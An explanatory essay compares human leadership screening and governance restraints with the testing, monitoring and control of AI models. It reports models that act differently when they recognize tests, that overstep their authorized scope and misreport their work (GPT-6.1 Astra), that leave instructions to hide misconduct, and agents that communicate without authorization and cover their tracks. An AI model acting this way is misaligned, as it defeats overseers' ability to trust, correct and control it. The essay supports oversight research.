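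Jobs also differ in what they demand. In Spain's example, the Army might send its best company commander to advise a foreign ally, but commanding soldiers much like oneself is poor preparation for persuading foreigners who don't have to obey. Likewise, a coding agent that asked permission when it had access to only one folder may behave differently when it runs a company's whole network, simply because it has more shortcuts available.

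An AI developer can build a simulated company, put a model in charge of the accounts, the staff and the security cameras, and run the simulation a thousand times to see how often the model wrecks the company. No employer can test a candidate for chief executive this way. But the results show how the model would use real power only if it behaves the same way in the simulation as it would with real power.

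### When a model recognizes the test

A model might recognize a test from an invented company name, a password that is suspiciously easy to find, or a situation that resembles published tests in its training text. Human candidates also know when they are being interviewed, so the Army asked people who had watched them at work for years as well.

Suppose a model recognizes nine in ten tests and never oversteps its limits in those, but oversteps in 10% of the jobs it takes to be real. The developer will then see it overstep in about 1% of tests. Running more tests would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 10%.

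Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The model might treat a simulated break-in as a game, as a person might rob a bank in a video game. So a developer can't correct the results just by assuming that the model will behave worse in real use.

One remedy is to build tests from real jobs and remove clues that they are tests. Another is to run each test twice, once with an obvious clue and once without. If the model behaves differently, the developer should distrust the better-looking result. The developer can also compare test results with a random sample of logs from real use, although by then the model is already in use.

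A developer can also look inside the model, which an employer can't do with a candidate. The developer could check whether a pattern like the one linked to misconduct in GPT-4o becomes active while a model is behaving well on a test, or look for a pattern that tracks whether the model classifies the situation as a test. This works only for patterns that someone has found and understood. A model could also be exploitative without showing any sign of deceit, as in *Exploitation Without Deception*.

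Two tests of the same model can also disagree even when the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. GPT‑6 Astra never went beyond its scope in OpenAI's own test, where GPT‑5.6 Sol often did. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A developer who had run only the first test would have been much too confident in Astra's restraint. Neither result shows that Astra recognized a test. The tests put it in different situations, and a model may learn restraint in one kind of situation but not another.

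### Drawing a leader by lot

Every method described so far tries to find the best candidate. In the eighteenth century, the University of Basel instead chose professors partly by lot, because powerful families had been getting their own people appointed. A law of 1718 required candidates to prove their qualifications first. If two or three were eligible, the university drew one by lot. If there were more, it divided the electors by lot into three groups, each group nominated one candidate by secret vote, and a final lottery decided among the three.

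Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, in *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (2020), tested a version of this in a computerized laboratory experiment. They define hubris as overconfident people using power to benefit themselves at other people's expense. They theorized that winning a contest confirms an overconfident person's belief in being exceptional, while winning a lottery does not. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to one of three ways of appointing group leaders: competition, lottery, or competition followed by a lottery. Participants' decisions affected how much money people received. The measure of hubris came from earlier experiments on the abuse of power.

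*Randomly selecting leaders could prove to be a remedy for hubris* (2020) reports that combining competition with a lottery significantly reduced hubris. Overconfident leaders chosen this way misused their power less than overconfident leaders chosen by competition alone. Because participants were randomly assigned to a selection method, the method probably caused the difference. But "significantly" means only that the difference is unlikely to be an accident, so the effect may still be small. Leaders in a laboratory also hold power briefly and over strangers, whereas a chief executive holds it for years and may forget that the job came from a lottery.

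This effect depends on what people conclude from winning, and there is no good reason to expect a language model to become humbler because its developer chose it by lot. But a lottery also reduces the reward for coming first, whatever the winner feels. In the earlier contest among ten equally able managers, the risk-taker whose results had a spread of 1.5 came first about 18% of the time. If the board drew by lot among the top three, she would get the job only about 12% of the time, close to the fair 10%.

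The same lottery would work on AI agents that break rules to score well. In the earlier example, an agent that exploited something nobody checked had an 81% chance of release when the developer averaged 25 tests. Drawing at random from the top three would cut this to about a third, but the chosen agent would be worse on average. With ten equally good candidates, the top score averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while the score of a candidate drawn from the top three averages 1.07. Some of that difference is luck, so losing it does no harm, but some is usually ability. A developer would probably do better to check how the leading agent got its score than to draw lots, if the check can find the cheating.

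### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT‑6.1 Astra, a capable model, because of how it behaved. The model was designed to finish complex jobs with little human help. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. But in tests it sometimes went beyond its authorized scope without asking, tried to use outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It was also more deceptive than the model it would have replaced.

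*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain described a trade-off between safety and other qualities, and Mint reports that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorized acts. The comparison with ambitious staff would predict this, since the model gained drive and lost restraint. But this is only one model, and press reports give no rates for either fault. GPT‑6 Astra was also more capable than its predecessor but did better on OpenAI's test of scope, so more capable models do not always score worse on restraint.

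The decision resembles the Army's rejection of 25 officers with excellent files. It also had a commercial cost, because OpenAI's rival Anthropic released a new model on the same day. The decision shows that a developer's tests can find such faults before release and that a company will sometimes act on them, but it can't show how many similar faults the tests miss.

An employer who rejects a candidate has to find another one, but OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Retraining could correct the fault, or it could only teach the model to pass the tests it had failed, which is the danger Redwood Research describes.

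The U.S. Army faced a milder version of this problem. About 15% of the officers it assessed in autumn 2021 had been through the process before, and it urged unsuccessful candidates to act on the feedback and try again. Candidates got general advice from a psychologist but never saw their colleagues' ratings, which made it harder for them to change only the behaviour those colleagues had reported. Redwood Research's advice to keep one measure of a model's work out of training serves the same purpose.

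OpenAI released GPT‑6.2 Astra in November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it was the company's first public model rated "high" risk for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, and that it reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI responded by widening its monitoring and tightening its filters on dangerous requests. Those measures limit what a model can do after release and would be needed even if it had passed every test of whether it stays within scope.

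## How organizations limit and remove ambitious leaders, and what carries over to AI

Some unsuitable people will get through any screening, so organizations also limit what their leaders can do and keep ways to remove them. The table lists the main restraints. Each depends on certain conditions and is likely to fail on an AI system if those conditions are missing.

| Restraint | What it should prevent | What it relies on |
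|---|---|---|
| Independent board | A chief executive judging their own work | Directors who have other interests and pay attention |
| Approval by a second person | Theft or a serious mistake by one employee | A colleague who would refuse to go along |
| Spending limit | A large loss before anyone notices | A limit that the spender can't raise |
| Outside audit | False accounts | An auditor who sees the records and can afford to lose the client |
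| Protected whistleblowing | Misconduct that superiors hide | Staff who notice it and can report it without losing their jobs |
| Recovery of pay | Profits now that turn into losses later | An executive who wants to keep the money |
| Fixed term | A leader becoming impossible to remove | A successor who is free to change course |
| Dismissal | Further harm, and misconduct by others who fear the same fate | A career worth protecting |

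How well these restraints work is hard to measure because companies usually choose their own. A company in trouble may appoint stricter directors, which makes strict boards look bad for business. A law that forces many companies to change at once gives researchers a better comparison.

### Overconfident chief executives before and after Sarbanes-Oxley

The United States passed such a law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The act required listed companies to have an audit committee of only independent directors, and it required chief executives to certify the accounts personally. It also stopped accounting firms from selling most other services to the companies they audited. New stock exchange rules required a majority of a company's directors to be independent.

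Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2015), in *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance*, examined whether these changes restrained overconfident chief executives. They measured confidence by the stock options that executives chose not to cash in. In their working paper, *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (2014), they used about 22,000 yearly records of American companies from 1992 to 2012 to estimate how strongly a chief executive's confidence was linked to the company's actions, both before and after the reform. The rows below use different units, so they can't be compared with one another.

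| Outcome | Link with confidence before | Link with confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, allowing for industry | 1.88 | 0.48 |
| Capital spending, allowing for differences between companies | 1.45 | 0.54 |
| Market value relative to assets | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Dividends | −0.23 | 0.05 |

Before the reform, companies with more confident chief executives spent more on things like buildings and equipment than others in their industry. About three quarters of this difference disappeared afterwards. Spending less helps shareholders only if the spending was wasteful, but these companies also became more valuable and their takeovers did better in the long run. After the reform, confidence was associated with a higher market value. This is some of the best evidence that ambition is useful when somebody limits it, since the same sort of executive did more for shareholders under closer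 supervision.

But the reform applied to nearly all these companies at once, soon after the technology boom of the late 1990s ended. Confident executives may have cut back because their own industries had slowed. The researchers adjusted for differences between years, but that removes only effects that were the same for all companies.

They therefore looked separately at companies that had already met the main requirements in every year from 1998 to 2001. If the reform caused the change, these companies should have changed little. Most effects in this group were too small to distinguish from zero, although one measure of risk still fell and dividends mostly still rose. A dividend tax cut may explain part of that rise. But only about 7,500 of the records showed whether a company had already complied, and a smaller sample makes real effects easier to miss. The test makes it more likely that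 the reform caused the change, but doesn't prove it.

Even if the reform was responsible, it combined several restraints, and the study can't show how much each contributed. Some of the improvement may also have been in the accounts rather than the business. *Can Reaching Corporate Income Goals Result in CEO Overconfidence?* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2015) describes a study by Karla Johnstone and two colleagues covering 1991 to 2009. After the reform, companies with overconfident chief executives were still more likely than others to inflate their earnings through accruals, which are entries for money that has not yet changed hands, but they were no longer more likely to meet or just beat analysts' forecasts. Johnstone concludes that at least some of the better performance Banerjee and colleagues found did not build lasting value.

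### Separate chairs, lawsuits and dismissal

In many American companies the chief executive also chairs the board, and so runs the meetings where directors assess the company. Studies have found no consistent gain in company performance from splitting the two jobs, although doing so should make the board more independent. The effect is hard to measure, partly because boards often split the jobs when a company is already doing badly.

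Who chairs the board may matter less than whether the directors can and do resist the chief executive. *Watching the Wolves* cites research in which companies made more and worse investments as chief executives gained control of their boards. It adds that there is little evidence on what counteracts this. Directors' attention also seems to matter, since busy and entrenched boards favour overconfident insiders most. In *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs*, a one-standard-deviation increase in confidence raised a typical internal candidate's chance of getting the top job from 25% to 30%.

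Fear of losing their jobs may deter chief executives better than fear of prosecution. *How Sarbanes-Oxley Changed Firms' Responses to Announcements of Earnings Restatements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rule requiring chief executives to certify the accounts has not led to successful prosecutions. Yet companies that corrected their published earnings became much more likely to replace the chief executive. The act did not require this, so the change seems to have come from the boards.

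Lawsuits may also restrain overconfident executives. In *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues found that shareholders were more likely to sue companies with overconfident executives, though less so after the reform. These executives seemed to become more cautious after a lawsuit, perhaps because they feared another one or because the board and its lawyers then watched them more closely.

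### How good results disarmed Enron's board

Enron had most of the restraints in the table, and most of its directors came from outside the company. In 1999 the board set aside Enron's rules on conflicts of interest so that the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that did business with the company. These deals helped Enron hide debts and losses, and Fastow made millions from them. Enron reported revenue of about $40 billion for 1999 and $100 billion for 2000, and went bankrupt in December 2001.

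Banerjee and colleagues describe Enron's board as permissive and prone to groupthink. They also cite a suggestion that overconfidence made the company's managers slow to see their mistakes and quick to take risks to cover them up. Enron's apparent success gave directors little obvious reason to doubt the managers. But some of that success came from deals the board had allowed, so it was weak evidence that the board had been wise to allow them.

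Enron's directors were formally independent, but this did not help much because they relied on management and the auditor for most of what they knew. The auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from Enron, so it had a lot to lose by objecting. An AI developer could make the same mistake as the directors by giving an agent more freedom because the reports it wrote about its own work look excellent.

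### Threats that mean nothing to a model

Clawing back pay would not restrain an AI system, because a model has no savings to lose. It also has no professional reputation to protect or family to support. The threat of dismissal could influence a model that aimed to stay in use, but a developer who used this threat would be relying on the motive that Redwood Research warns about.

Fear of loss can still influence the company that makes the model. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". These are allegations, but a lawsuit gives executives a reason to restrain their models even if the models have nothing to fear. A company could also take back an executive's bonus for any year in which it released a model that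 later caused serious harm.

People also act slowly and in one place. A chief executive needs months to buy another company, so a board that meets every two months has a chance to object. An AI agent can take thousands of actions between meetings. A supervisor asked to approve every action would be overloaded and soon approve most of them unread, as Aghion and Tirole's model of delegation implies. People can instead reserve their approval for the few actions that would be hard to undo, provided that software blocks any other action outside the agent's authorized scope.

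Copying an AI agent also weakens limits that work well for one person. A company that lets each manager spend $500 without approval can usually absorb the loss if one of them wastes it. If the company runs a thousand copies of an agent under the same rule, they could spend $500,000 before any of them needed permission. The company therefore has to limit what all the copies spend together.

### Copies make poor second signatories

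Requiring a second person's approval works because the two people are unlikely to make the same mistake or want the same dishonest thing. If three reviewers each miss 20% of improper payments, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of those payments will get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

Now suppose the reviewers are copies of one model. Each still misses 20% of improper payments, but half of these misses come from a blind spot they all share. About 10% of improper payments will then get past all three. Thirty copies would do hardly any better, because every copy misses the same 10%. A different model might have different blind spots, but it may have learned from much of the same text, so the company would need to test whether the two make different mistakes.

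It would be worse for copies of a model to share aims than to share blind spots. An employee who refuses to help a colleague steal has a separate career to protect, and may hope to be promoted for reporting the theft. Copies of a model have no such rivalry unless their developer creates it. Having many agents is therefore not enough for Madison's plan to make ambition counteract ambition.

Fixed terms may have the same problem. They restrain leaders partly because a successor can examine what the previous leader did without having to defend it. Developers replace models often, so AI systems already serve short terms. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT‑5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving instructions for later versions to hide errors and misconduct from users. A model's successor may therefore not review its work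 independently.

### Limits, records and withdrawal

Some restraints work better on AI systems than on people. A manager's spending limit depends on the finance department noticing when the manager exceeds it, but software can block an AI agent's payment before it goes through, every time and for every copy of the agent. A company can also let an agent read one set of files and no others, whereas an employee can overhear confidential information from colleagues. These advantages last only while the agent can't change its own limits.

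Records can also be far more complete for AI agents than for executives, whose private conversations usually go unrecorded. A company can keep every message an agent sends and every file it opens, so an auditor could check a complete history instead of a few interviews and receipts. It still matters who controls the records. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that over the summer OpenAI's agents communicated with one another without authorization and tried to cover their tracks.

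AI systems are also easier to dismiss than executives in some ways. A sacked executive keeps their knowledge and contacts, may take loyal staff along, and sometimes sues. A developer can withdraw a single permission from every copy of a model within minutes, leave the rest of its work untouched, and restore the permission later. Employers rarely have such precise control over a senior manager. This control is less useful once customers depend on the model.

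A bank that catches one dishonest seller learns little about the others, but if a developer finds that one copy of a model falsifies its reports, every other copy probably would in the same situation. So the developer can't solve the problem by replacing that copy with another.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

For a long time, outside testers mostly saw a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is training a model or using it internally. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, says pre-release tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face. Testing a finished model also can't check important parts of the developer's procedures, such as whether its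 monitoring covers every use of a model.

In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic went further at first. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company computers and much the same access as its own risk teams. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of how the models work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, which removes one reason they might favor it.

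Six people may be too few to make much use of complete records. Jacob Krell, who works for a cybersecurity company, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He compares them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with the research organizations METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. ITPro reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

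Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet, and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

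Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how much an audit depends on its details. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. It can also limit how much evidence Apollo publishes. In return, Apollo can tell the public what limits it worked under. That right is valuable because it helps readers judge whether an evaluator found nothing or was not allowed to look.

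### Employees who speak up

When auditors don't know where to look, they depend on staff who do. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to KJZZ, Balesni denied leaking any of OpenAI's intellectual property and said the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. Two of the three had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

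Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but either way the dismissals could discourage others from speaking up. The three wrote in an open letter that former colleagues had become afraid to speak (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping the outside evaluators.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo only partly solves this problem. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. Someone who wants to report a superior may well stay silent under that rule. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, but this doesn't protect an employee who wants to remain anonymous.

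AI systems could also report misconduct, including misconduct by other agents. An agent has no wage to lose, so it doesn't need a human whistleblower's protections. But the developer decides what the agent reports and to whom, so it can't replace an employee willing to contradict the developer.

### Voluntary restraints

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four layers resemble the restraints on a large company, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and other reports describe:

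1. Controls on the models themselves, including measures to stop them from hacking or gaining access to systems they should not enter.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets faults repaired.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The AI Responsibility Accord fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), and companies joined it voluntarily. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. Sarbanes-Oxley, by contrast, bound even companies that would have preferred not to change, and Banerjee and colleagues found little change in companies that already met its requirements. If AI companies adopt only the controls they would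 have chosen anyway, the accord may change little too.

Developers have also suspended models, much as an employer might send an executive home during an investigation. In 2026 OpenAI stopped its staff from using a model trained for long tasks until it had strengthened its monitoring, and it later cancelled the release of GPT‑6.1 Astra. A suspension stops every copy at once and is easy to reverse. But the company that decides on it also loses by it, and can end it when a rival gets ahead.

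A slowdown across the industry is harder to arrange. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had seen internal data and interviewed staff under an arrangement that predated the six-person team. Anthropic redacted much of the report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drove the speed-up would help others go faster. The public could not have learned about the speed-up without METR's access, but METR had no power to slow the company down.
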